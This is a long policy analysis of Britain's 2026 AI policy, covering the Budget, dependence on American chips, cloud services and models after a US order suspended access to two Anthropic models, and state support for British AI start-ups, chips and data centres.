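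Others were more interested in the rules than the money. Koopman reported on Budget day that Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the firm Valliance, welcomed the Budget's emphasis on safety but said businesses needed clearer guidance. His request was reasonable, since ministers were still deciding how to handle liability for cyber breaches and the testing of AI models.

Think tanks were harsher, although they were judging the Budget as a whole. *Re:Act Autumn Budget* (Re:State, 2026) called it "dizzyingly heavy with measures, yet woefully light on impact". The AI package is open to the criticism that it has too many measures, since it divides less than £700 million in fixed sums among twelve projects. The criticism about impact is harder to apply, because a well-run unit of a few dozen experts can achieve a lot in a field where the government has very few.

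The Institute for Government's *John Healey’s underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) criticised Healey for putting off difficult choices. For AI, one of those choices is how long to fund the Biosecurity Lab and the cyber projects. They will need staff and computing power every year, and experts may hesitate to leave secure jobs for organisations with no published funding period. The next spending review would be the natural time to set one.

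## Why Britain fears depending on foreign AI

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology (CST), the expert body that advises the prime minister and cabinet, sent Narayan a letter. It warned that Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer", a country that pays a lot for AI and has little say in it. The letter became public on 19 October, five days before the "let rip" report.

Britain is in a weaker position as a customer for AI than for jets. British airlines buy their jets from abroad and few people worry about it, partly because Boeing and Airbus compete for the orders. But only a handful of companies sell the best AI models, and nearly all of them answer to the US government. In June 2026 one of those companies switched off its two newest models worldwide, a few hours after an order from Washington.

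### The council's advice

The council wants Britain to have AI sovereignty, but it doesn't think Britain should make everything itself. It defines the term as having enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet the country's goals, gain economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*. "Enough" is doing a lot of work in that definition, and a minister could claim to have met it on fairly thin evidence. The four recommendations are more definite:

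- Build a clear overview of Britain's AI ecosystem, including its infrastructure.
- Improve coordination, with a single official to oversee investment decisions.
- Invest in skills, research, data and public trust.
- Develop selected AI capabilities at home, and keep trusted access to the leading models.

The rest of the plan depends on the overview. A hospital that buys a program from a British company may not know that the program relies mainly on an American model. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the council said ministers had to know "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable" and where Britain could lead. The second recommendation has become harder to follow since July, because Burnham's reorganisation divided AI policy between the Cabinet Office and the business department.

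For the fourth, the council suggested trying out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and reserving time on the national supercomputers for the trials. It also asked ministers to consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science.

The October Budget included money to buy research from British firms, but not the national plan that the council wanted. On the morning of the Budget, the trade body UKAI was still asking for one and calling the government's approach too fragmented (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). A year earlier, *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), by researchers at Cambridge's ai@cam, had made the same complaint and argued that Britain needed one strategy linking research, industrial policy and government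 purchasing.

The word "customer" is the council's. When Narayan explained his own strategy to MPs that July, he talked about "leverage".

### Who supplies what

Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's history. The assistant is an application that sends the text to a model, which runs on computers that the hospital or its supplier rents from a cloud company. Those computers sit in a data centre, and most of their value is in the chips. A failure at any of these layers can stop the summary, but some layers are much easier to replace than others. The times in this table are rough estimates.

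| Layer | Main suppliers | What a supplier or its government could stop | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other American designers, with factories in Taiwan and South Korea | New deliveries | Years |
| Data centres | British and foreign operators, on British soil | Service to a customer, or investment in new sites | Months if there is spare space, years if not |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A customer's account, or one service on it | Months to years |
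| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Access to a closed model, within hours | Days or weeks, if a similar model is available |
| Applications | Many firms, including Palantir and Microsoft | Licences, updates and support | Weeks for a simple tool, years for a hospital system |

Chips are the layer of AI that Britain is least able to replace. If the United States banned further sales, chips already in British data centres would keep working, so Britain would have a few years before they wore out or fell behind newer ones. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but still allows them to Britain.

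Britain's shortage of data centres is a bigger worry than the risk of losing access to them. Narayan told MPs that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". A foreign government cannot remove a data centre from Britain, and British law applies inside it. But an American owner still has to obey American law, so a site in Britain gives only partial protection.

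Dependence on foreign cloud services is probably the hardest to escape. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. A customer that switches has to copy its data, rewrite software that uses the old provider's tools, and retrain its staff.

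American cloud companies also have to answer to American courts. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from any provider within US jurisdiction, wherever it is stored. An American warrant served on Microsoft can therefore cover files in London. Civio, a British cloud company, told Parliament that providers had no legal duty to tell customers about such demands, and called this "a structural condition of the infrastructure", Computer Weekly reported. Civio competes with the American firms and benefits from worries about them, but it describes the law's reach accurately. Critics have faulted DSIT for not looking into the implications.

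The Act still requires American investigators to get a legal order, which the provider can challenge. Britain also benefits, because an agreement in force since 2022 lets British investigators request data directly from American companies. A hospital can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, leaving the provider nothing readable to hand over. That protection is less useful for AI, since a model normally has to process unencrypted text to answer.

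The Cloud Act lets the US see data but not switch services off, which it can do through sanctions and export controls. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

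The best-known dispute over applications is about Palantir, an American company that manages data for the NHS. Dame Chi Onwurah opened a Commons debate on technology sovereignty on 10 March 2026 and said that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, had a worldview "at odds with British values", according to Computer Weekly. She objects to the company's influence over a public institution, and would do so even if there were no risk of losing the service.

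Models are the quickest layer to replace or lose. A company can often switch its software to another model by changing a few lines of code, though it then has to check that the new model works as well. In June, British users quickly lost access to a model.

### The American cut-off in June

Anthropic launched two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that were using it to defend computer systems.

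Anthropic received an export control order from the US government at 5:21pm Washington time on the Friday. Such orders normally restrict the sale of goods like weapons or chips. This one required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, several accounts describe the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

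The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's protections. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said other public models could do the same things, but it complied.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Many businesses use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service. According to LBC, Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". British companies lost the models even if they had an Amazon contract and a British data centre.

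Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street, then under Keir Starmer, asked the White House for a British exemption. American officials put the chances at zero, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. The refusal must have been galling, because AISI had helped test Fable 5's protections in the weeks before its launch.

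On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have waited a little longer, because Anthropic promised only to reconnect those services "as quickly as possible" (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

Britain therefore lost the two models for nearly three weeks. The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's. Organisations using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their systems lost more, since nothing else on the market was as good at finding them.

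The episode is better evidence of the US government's power than of the harm done by using it. The order made no exception for allies, even though the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had described an American offer of "sovereign AI technologies" to them only four months earlier.

Britain was also lucky that the order was so clumsy that American customers lost the models too. This gave Anthropic and the White House strong reasons to settle quickly. A future order might affect only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If companies build such controls, the US government will be able to cut off British users without affecting American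 ones, and it will face much less pressure at home to end the ban.

The settlement gave the US government more influence over later models. Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to its most powerful models for testing before a broad release. The White House reportedly put those agencies first in September, when AISI temporarily lost its own early access. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's earlier access as a system of "patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of the US government.

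Onwurah's science committee drew on the cut-off in a report on sovereignty that July. She had been pressing the government on the subject since the spring. In April, Narayan (2026) answered a letter from her, calling sovereignty "complex and multifaceted" and offering to meet her to discuss it.

A complete American ban on AI exports to Britain seems very unlikely, because it would deprive American companies of a lucrative market and push their customers towards rivals. Smaller threats are more plausible, and the US has already used technology as leverage. In December 2025 it paused a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over trade disputes that included food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Dependence affects the "let rip" warning because a minister who wants to impose new duties on American AI companies has to consider what the US government might withhold in return.

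### Narayan's three steps

On 8 July, a week after the models came back, Liam Byrne asked Narayan how Britain could reduce the risk in its relationship with the United States. Narayan began by giving two tests of whether a country is sovereign in AI (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The country must have access to essential inputs and be able to shape the technology according to its values. The second test is close to the council's idea of influence.

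He then described a "ladder of strategic leverage" with three steps:

1. Secure enough of the things Britain cannot make. One of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, which he called the largest deployment in Europe.
2. Buy from several suppliers. He had gone to see the chip companies Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, as well as British ones, to speed up their work with Britain.
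3. Build "full-fat British" technology in a few areas. His list included chips for inference (running a trained model), AI for drug and materials discovery, and applications in cyber security and national security.

He didn't want to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a British frontier language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. He thought Britain was stronger in other kinds of AI, such as computer vision and mathematical discovery. The government supports British AI with an investment fund, a plan for British chips and special zones for data centres.

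The first step would have done little for Britain in June. Fable 5 is a closed model that only Anthropic and its cloud partners can run, so an extra 100,000 chips in Britain could not have brought it back. With enough chips, though, Britain could run its own copies of open-weight models. These are a few months behind the best closed models, but Britain could tolerate that for most office work.

Who owns the chips also affects how useful they are in an emergency. An American cloud company would have to follow a US government order even for chips in Scotland. The number of chips is large for Britain but ordinary for the industry. Elon Musk's company xAI put about 100,000 such chips into a single site in Memphis in 2024, mainly to train one family of models.

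Buying from several suppliers protects Britain better against a problem at one company than against a US government restriction. In June, a business that had already tested its software with an OpenAI or Google model could switch to it within days. But all three chip companies that Narayan named are American. They give Britain an alternative if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short of stock, but not if the US Commerce Department bans chip exports. They also aren't entirely separate from Nvidia, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder.

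The same is true of models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other, but the White House can instruct all three. To spread that risk, Britain would also have to buy from other countries, for example from the French company Mistral. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Britain would be nervous about using them in a hospital or a ministry, though it could at least inspect them and run them on its own computers.

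The third step deals with the cause of the problem, but slowly and indirectly. If other countries needed British chips or scientific models, they would think harder before cutting Britain off. Byrne summed up this part of the strategy as "become indispensable". However, a British model for discovering drugs could not have replaced Fable 5 for a programmer in Leeds.

The Netherlands has something like that position. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so the American chip industry cannot do without it. Even so, the US persuaded the Dutch government to restrict sales of those machines to China. Other governments listen to a country they can't do without, but they also put pressure on it. Britain already has AISI's expertise and Google DeepMind's headquarters, but they weren't enough to win it an exemption in June.

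Narayan expected Britain to have much more leverage over the next five years than in the past 15 to 20, and he didn't want the country to be "building data centres with foreign chips" in three to five years. That target is ambitious. A British firm might well design a good inference chip by then, but it would probably still need a factory in Taiwan to make it.

### Building more at home

Some people think the ladder is too modest. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the technology executives who asked for £20 billion in September wanted it for sovereign AI infrastructure. After the cut-off, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argued that Britain could not rely on its allies and should do more to build a full set of technologies, from the chips upwards. UKAI warned that Britain could become a "vassal state".

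Supporters of a British language model can fairly argue that it would be useful without being the best in the world. Ministries and hospitals could adapt it to British law and medicine, and they could fall back on it because nobody abroad could withdraw it. Open-weight models already offer much of this for free, but Britain depends on foreign companies to keep publishing them. The Turing Institute's open-source model would give Britain some protection if they stopped, and might cost far less than a frontier model, particularly if it built on existing open work.

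The £20 billion that the executives want would not make Britain fully self-reliant. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The executives' figure is less than a tenth of that, and Narayan told MPs that chips account for 70% to 75% of the value of a data centre. At that rate, spending £20 billion on data centres would send around £14 billion to chip companies, nearly all of them foreign. Britain would own more of the equipment but would still need the same suppliers to replace it.

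### Buying the best

The Tony Blair Institute takes roughly the opposite view, that Britain should worry less about who makes its AI and more about using it. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries that deploy AI quickly will gain "a lasting advantage" and that slower ones will lose influence. On this view, money Britain spends rebuilding what it could rent can't be spent on using AI in hospitals and factories. The institute is not neutral, since its biggest donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells cloud services.

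Narayan himself made a narrower version of the argument, telling MPs that a country which gave up "buying the frontier" for its defence would accept serious compromises in its security. For example, if cyber attackers have the newest model and British defenders use a domestic one that is a year behind, the attackers will often find a flaw first, and a sovereign model is not worth having if it leaves hospitals easier to hack.

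This is a good reason to keep buying American models, but it leaves open what Britain should do when it can't buy them. The Blair Institute published its paper in January, five months before the cut-off. The more a country builds around the best foreign model, the more it loses if that model becomes unavailable, so faster adoption makes a fallback more important.

Dacombe thinks worries about AI safety are pushing Britain towards choices that could leave it more vulnerable. She argues that it should make more of its soft power, which is a less expensive source of influence. Persuasion can work, as AISI got its access back in September, but it failed completely in June. The difference may be that AISI had something to offer the companies, whereas Starmer was asking the White House for a favour.

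Britain could also share the cost with other countries. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), from the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, describes four options for medium-sized powers: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Narayan's ladder combines specialising with hedging, and in practice it leaves Britain closely aligned with the US, but none of its three steps involves sharing sovereignty.

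France, Germany, Canada and Japan all lost access to the same models on the same evening, and any of them might pay for part of a common open model or agree to share computing power in an emergency. Europe did something similar with Airbus, which ended American dominance of the market for large airliners, although that took about thirty years and large subsidies. Joint projects are slow because each country wants the jobs, and Britain would have to negotiate from outside the EU.

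Meanwhile, the government could make the next cut-off less harmful without building anything. It could require important public services to test a second model in advance, preferably one from another country or an open-weight model running on British computers. Contracts could make suppliers disclose which models their products use, which would also provide some of the overview the council asked for. Testing a spare model takes staff time and some computing power, and the spare may be noticeably worse. But a hospital that had already tested one could switch in an afternoon, rather than spending what might be weeks checking that the replacement was safe for patients.

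## How the state backs British AI companies, chips and data centres

Part of Narayan's answer to foreign dependence is to get British companies to make more of the technology Britain uses. The government supports them through four main programmes and gets something different in return from each.

| Programme | What the state gives | What it gets back | Who has benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | Up to £10m per company, supercomputer time, fast visas | Shares | Callosum, Olix, Fractile, Agon and others |
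| Chip purchase promise | £146.8m in contracts | Chips for public supercomputers | Fractile, Olix, Lumai |
| AI growth zones | Faster planning and power connections, £5m per zone, cheaper power in some areas | Private data centres, jobs, tax revenue | Data centre operators, including Vantage and Microsoft |
| Public services competition | Research contracts, from a scheme now worth £180m | Early use of new technology | Arondite, Doubleword |

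### The Sovereign AI Fund

The Treasury set aside the original £500 million in June 2025, hoping to help "national AI champions" emerge, Out-Law News reported. Narayan named the venture capitalist James Wise as chair that November in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025). Ministers planned to launch the fund in April 2026 at Wayve, a British self-driving car company, according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.

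The fund works much like a private venture capital firm. Suppose it pays £10 million for a tenth of a young company. If the company is worth £1 billion ten years later, and the fund still owns a tenth, its shares are worth £100 million. If the company fails, the fund loses its £10 million. Many start-ups fail, so a venture fund relies on a few big successes to cover its losses.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund normally invests between £1 million and £10 million, on the same terms as a private investor, according to its website. It started with five priorities: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and tools for checking that AI is safe.

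The state can also offer a company things that a private investor can't, such as fast-track visas for foreign staff and up to a million hours of free GPU time on public supercomputers. A million hours is enough to run about 114 GPUs continuously for a year, and would cost £2 million at a rental price of £2 an hour. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names some of the companies using Isambard-AI, including Odyssey, which develops AI that learns how the world works, and Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes.

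By September the fund had backed eleven companies, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026). It first invested in Callosum, a London start-up whose software helps AI models run on several types of chip at once. It later backed the chip designers Olix and Fractile, as well as Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI.

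The investment in Fractile, based in London and Bristol, is the largest of these deals, but the state's share was probably tiny. The fund joined an investment round of more than £500 million, which valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund kept to its £10 million limit, it supplied at most 2% of the money and owns at most 0.2% of the company. A stake that small could still make a profit, but it gives the government no say if Fractile wants to move abroad. Fractile would very probably have raised the money without the fund.

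The same investment matters more to a younger company. At Agon's valuation of $450 million, £10 million would buy about 3% of the company. A company at an even earlier stage, whose product doesn't work yet, may need the fund's money to survive.

In October HM Treasury gave the fund another £60 million and a new field to invest in, which the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) calls Physical and Industrial AI. This would cover products such as robots and factory machinery. The choice is sensible because British manufacturers have data on how their machines behave that an American chatbot company can't copy from the internet. But robots are expensive to develop, and £60 million would pay for only six investments of the maximum size the fund allows.

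The Cabinet Office put the Budget addition at £140 million and did not explain the difference. A likely explanation is that it also counted money for the fund's procurement scheme, which grew from £100 million in August to £180 million in December. That £80 million increase plus the £60 million makes £140 million. But the Treasury's October list had only £60 million for procurement, which leaves £20 million unexplained.

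### American owners

*Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026), a New Statesman article published on 7 July, used disclosures under the Freedom of Information Act to report that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. Starmer's government made these investments, but Burnham's has kept the fund and given it more money. Darling connects the figure to a complaint that owners of British essentials such as water and energy take out profit when they should invest, which he describes as central to Burnham's economic thinking. He fears that the same will happen with AI.

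The finding covers very few companies. If the fund had backed about ten by then, "more than a third" could mean four, and reclassifying one would noticeably change the share.

The kind of American ownership also matters. American investors may hold most of the shares, or the founders may have put a Delaware parent company above the British one because American investors prefer it. In the second case, the founders, staff and laboratory could all still be in Cambridge. Britain would get the jobs and much of the expertise, but the US government might be able to give orders to the parent company, as it did to Anthropic in June.

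The day after the article appeared, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that he and the technology secretary had brought "a laser-sharp focus on British sovereignty" to their work and had shifted attention from big technology companies to small ones. The fund's investments fit the claim about small companies better than the one about sovereignty.

Barring American shareholders would be a mistake, because British start-ups often can't raise enough money at home. Fractile's investors in November included Google's parent, Alphabet, through its investment arm CapitalG. The government could instead require companies to keep their headquarters and patents in Britain for some years, or to repay public support if they leave. It can also block a takeover that threatens national security, under a 2021 Act that covers AI and chips. That power would have been useful when Google bought DeepMind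 in 2014 and when the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm, Britain's leading chip designer, in 2016.

### Why inference chips

Narayan told MPs that inference was "where the future of chips is going". Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months, so few developers will risk it on anything but proven hardware, usually Nvidia's. Inference is an easier market for a new chipmaker to enter, because a customer can send a small share of its requests to the new chip, compare cost and speed, and send more if the results are good.

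The chips also have more room for improvement. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each new word or part of a word. It often spends longer waiting for data than calculating. A chip that moves data faster can therefore outperform a more powerful general-purpose one while using less electricity. Lumai, an Oxford company, is trying a different approach, using light for some of the calculations.

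The Council for Science and Technology advised ministers on chip design a year before its letter about AI customers. Its six recommendations in *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) covered training, finance and access to facilities. On 8 June 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced a fuller programme, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). It combines just over £1.1 billion of public and private money. The largest item is £750 million for a supercomputer that will use several types of chip and is due in 2030.

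The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* estimated that 5% of the world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue in the early 2030s. It put the revenue of Britain's whole semiconductor industry at £10.6 billion, rising to about £17 billion by 2030 if growth was fast. Fifty billion dollars is more than twice the 2030 figure, so the 5% share looks like an aspiration.

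### How the purchase promise works

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that isn't on sale yet, provided it meets a standard set in advance. In November 2025 Narayan offered up to £100 million for AI chips on these terms, and the Hardware Plan raised this to £150 million. To qualify, the chips must outperform the best hardware already available.

A chip start-up faces two large risks. The chip may not work, or it may work but find no buyers because data centre operators don't want to be the first to try it. Suppose development costs £40 million and the chip has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it has a 50% chance of finding a big first customer, which would bring in £120 million after production costs. The chance of success is therefore 25%, and the expected income is £30 million. A sensible investor would refuse, because that is less than the cost of development.

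Now suppose the government promises to be that customer if the chip meets the standard. The chance of getting paid rises to 50% and the expected income to £60 million, so the investment is worth making. The chip is no more likely to work, but the start-up is sure of a first buyer if it does. Taxpayers pay nothing if the chip fails, whereas with a grant they would have lost their money.

The government had planned to award the contracts in summer 2026. It announced on 6 December that they had gone to Fractile, Olix and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The contracts are worth £146.8 million and should create 450 jobs, which is about £326,000 per job, though the state also gets chips.

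A delay of several months matters to a small company that is paying engineers and has little income. It is also unclear whether all the chosen companies needed help. Fractile had already raised £165 million in May and more than £500 million in November, so it wasn't short of investors. A government order may still help it win other customers, but Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford University, probably gains more.

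Donors had a similar problem in 2009, when they promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The scheme helped vaccines reach many millions of children. But the first two manufacturers to benefit had nearly finished developing theirs by then, so critics doubted that the promise had led to much new research.

The government now owns shares in Fractile and Olix and is also one of their customers. This makes sense if it has picked good companies, because each kind of support makes the other more valuable. But it also gives officials a reason to be lenient when they judge whether a chip meets the standard, since rejecting it would reduce the value of the state's shares. Having people outside government test the chips and publish the results would help guard against this.

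### Edinburgh and the shortage of designers

In October the Treasury also promised new investment in AI chip design in Edinburgh. The only item in its package specifically for chips was £18 million for a UK Advanced Chip Design Academy, which may be the Edinburgh project or part of it. Edinburgh is also getting a £750 million national supercomputer for scientific modelling, which is separate from the £750 million one in the Hardware Plan.

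Spending a modest sum on training chip designers is probably worthwhile. The Hardware Plan estimates that the semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030, and a purchase promise can't help much if the winners all compete for the same few engineers. But new designers need years of training, so students who start in 2027 will hardly affect the chips in the 2030 supercomputer.

Start-ups also need somewhere to prove that their chips work. The Scaling Inference Lab, funded by the research agency ARIA, runs real AI tasks on new hardware so that investors and customers can see how it performs. In December Narayan gave it £25 million and announced £9.8 million for a similar facility in Durham, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). Amazon also offered British chip designers up to £25 million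 in credits for its cloud service, which is useful but brings in another American supplier.

### AI growth zones

An AI growth zone is an area where the government makes it easier to build data centres. A large data centre normally needs planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, and the connection can take years. In a growth zone, the government speeds up planning decisions and helps arrange power. A delivery unit also helps developers find customers for the computing capacity they build.

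Local mayors, councils and universities bid for the zones together with companies. By January 2026 ministers had chosen five, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the government's AI strategy. Two are in Wales, and the others are in Scotland, north-east England and Culham, Oxfordshire. The report credits them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.

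Nearly all that money is private. Each zone gets £5 million of public money to encourage local use of AI, and Narayan told MPs that there had been "almost none" beyond the practical help with planning and permits. The programme costs the state very little, but most of the £28.2 billion is only planned or promised. The progress report listed moving the zones from "designation to delivery" as work still to do. Some of the data centres would have come to Britain without a zone.

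The investment creates few jobs for its size, about one for every £1.9 million. South Wales expects more than 5,000 jobs over ten years from roughly £10 billion across eight sites, including the old Ford engine plant at Bridgend. Data centres need many builders but few permanent staff. Chips make up most of their cost, so a large part of the £28.2 billion will go abroad.

### The price of power

A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses about 876 million kilowatt-hours, so every extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds nearly £9 million to its annual bill. In 2023 British industry paid about four times as much for electricity as American industry. At average prices, that gap would cost such a data centre more than £100 million a year. Chips cost more than power, but their price is much the same everywhere. A company can cut its electricity bill by building in Texas or Norway instead.

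The government offers cheaper energy to growth zones in Scotland and north-east England. There is a good argument for this in Scotland, which often produces more wind power than the grid can carry south. Consumers then pay wind farms to switch off. A data centre nearby could use some of that electricity, so part of its discount might cost nobody anything. The other three zones, including the one in South Wales, get no discount.

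Who pays for the rest of the discount matters more when the customer is a rich foreign company. The South Wales zone involves Microsoft and Vantage, another American company. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron has complained that American firms gain most from the zones and their cut-price electricity. When Liam Byrne put her objection to Narayan in July, Narayan replied that the zones were "foundational". He argued that Britain had so little computing capacity that it couldn't develop its own AI companies for the NHS or national security without the zones.

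That is a fair answer if British companies can use the capacity, but an American owner may fill its data centre with its own services or rent it to whoever pays most. In return for cheap power, ministers could ask operators to reserve some capacity for British start-ups and public services, and to try British chips. Narayan's November letter set a goal of having these chips in the zones alongside established brands, but didn't make it a condition.

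### The state as a customer

Small companies find it hard to sell to the government because officials usually want suppliers with a long record and plenty of cash. The Sovereign AI procurement scheme is meant to make this easier. Companies compete to solve a problem set by a public body, and the winners can receive some of the money upfront. They test their product in real conditions and keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product elsewhere.

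According to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the first four contests opened on 31 August:

- NHS: automating paperwork, coordinating care and helping staff make decisions
- Computing: getting more work out of AI hardware
- Defence: connecting military data safely to advanced AI
- AI agents: testing how secure and reliable they are

Narayan named the first two winners on 2 December. Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword received £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on computers in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The company aims to halve the cost of running the models.

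Both projects would have been useful in June, because a ministry that can switch models easily and has open-weight ones running in the UK is much less vulnerable to an order from Washington. If the products work, the £5.1 million may be the best-value spending in this part of the government's policy.

The two contracts use only about 3% of the £180 million. Neither is for the NHS, although the government promoted the scheme mainly as a way to fix public services. The Royal Navy was already using Arondite's platform, so the company wasn't an outsider. The harder test will come after a successful pilot, when the NHS or the defence ministry has to find money for a full contract. Many promising public-sector pilots end at that point.

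### A small budget in an expensive industry

The fund, the Hardware Plan and the procurement scheme total about £1.8 billion, which includes some private money and will be spent over several years. That is around 9% of the £20 billion that technology executives asked for in September. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025. At that rate, it would spend £1.8 billion in ten days and £20 billion in about fifteen weeks.

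The comparison with Alphabet is a good reason not to compete on the size of data centres. It matters less for chip design, where a few hundred million pounds can be enough for a company to make substantial progress. But the fund is small even for chip design, since Fractile's November round alone raised about as much as the fund has to invest in total.

The government would also struggle to invest £20 billion well in young companies. That sum would fund 2,000 investments of £10 million each, and Britain has only 5,800 AI companies, according to the fund's website. The executives were thinking of infrastructure, where the money could be spent much faster.

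### Too cautious, or too keen to pick winners?

A week before the Budget, MPs accused another public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), of being too cautious. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* that the Public Accounts Committee wanted UKRI, which funds much of Britain's research, to take more shares in the companies it supports. The committee found that British universities create more companies and patents for their research money than American ones, but these companies struggle to raise the capital to grow. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, thought taxpayers should get "a fair return" when an idea they paid for succeeds.

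The Sovereign AI Fund takes shares, so it already does what the committee asked of UKRI. The procurement scheme, by contrast, leaves all the intellectual property with the company. This makes the contracts more attractive to start-ups, but if a start-up turns a £2 million pilot into a billion-pound business, taxpayers will get only the product they paid for and some tax. A small royalty would be a reasonable compromise.

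The trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, had a different complaint. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told City AM that the fund and the Hardware Plan were welcome but that "nothing joins them together", Koopman reported. As a criticism of chip policy, this is a little unfair, because a company such as Fractile can get investment from the fund, prove its design in a public laboratory and sell it to a public supercomputer. Flagg is right about data centres, which involve the biggest sums, because no rule links the growth zones to these schemes.

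Some people would object to the state choosing companies at all. Officials know less about chips than specialist investors do, and don't lose their own money when they are wrong. Companies may win support through skilled lobbying rather than good engineering. Once a minister has publicly backed a company, it is also hard to stop funding it.

The state also backed a chip company in 1978, when a Labour government set up Inmos, with designers in Bristol and a factory in Newport. Its best-known chip, the transputer, was admired but never became the standard Inmos had hoped for, and the state sold its stake in 1984. However, Inmos had later benefits that nobody could have put in a business case in 1978. Its engineers helped make Bristol a centre of chip design, where Fractile now employs people, and the Newport factory still makes chips, under American ownership.

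Graphcore, a later Bristol company, designed AI chips and was worth $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2023 it urged the government to use British chips in a planned supercomputer. It didn't get the order it wanted, and SoftBank bought it the following year, reportedly for less than investors had put in. A government promise to buy its chips might have saved Graphcore, or it might have spent taxpayers' money on chips that other customers had turned down.

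The fund tries to avoid bad choices by investing on market terms, often alongside private investors who have made their own checks. But a company that attracts eager private investors may not need public money, and if none are interested, they may have good reason to stay away. The case for state support is strongest when a company's work is worth more to Britain than to its shareholders. Doubleword's fallback models pass that test quite easily, because investors don't get paid for keeping a ministry running during an American ban, but a small stake in a £5 billion chip company is much harder to justify.

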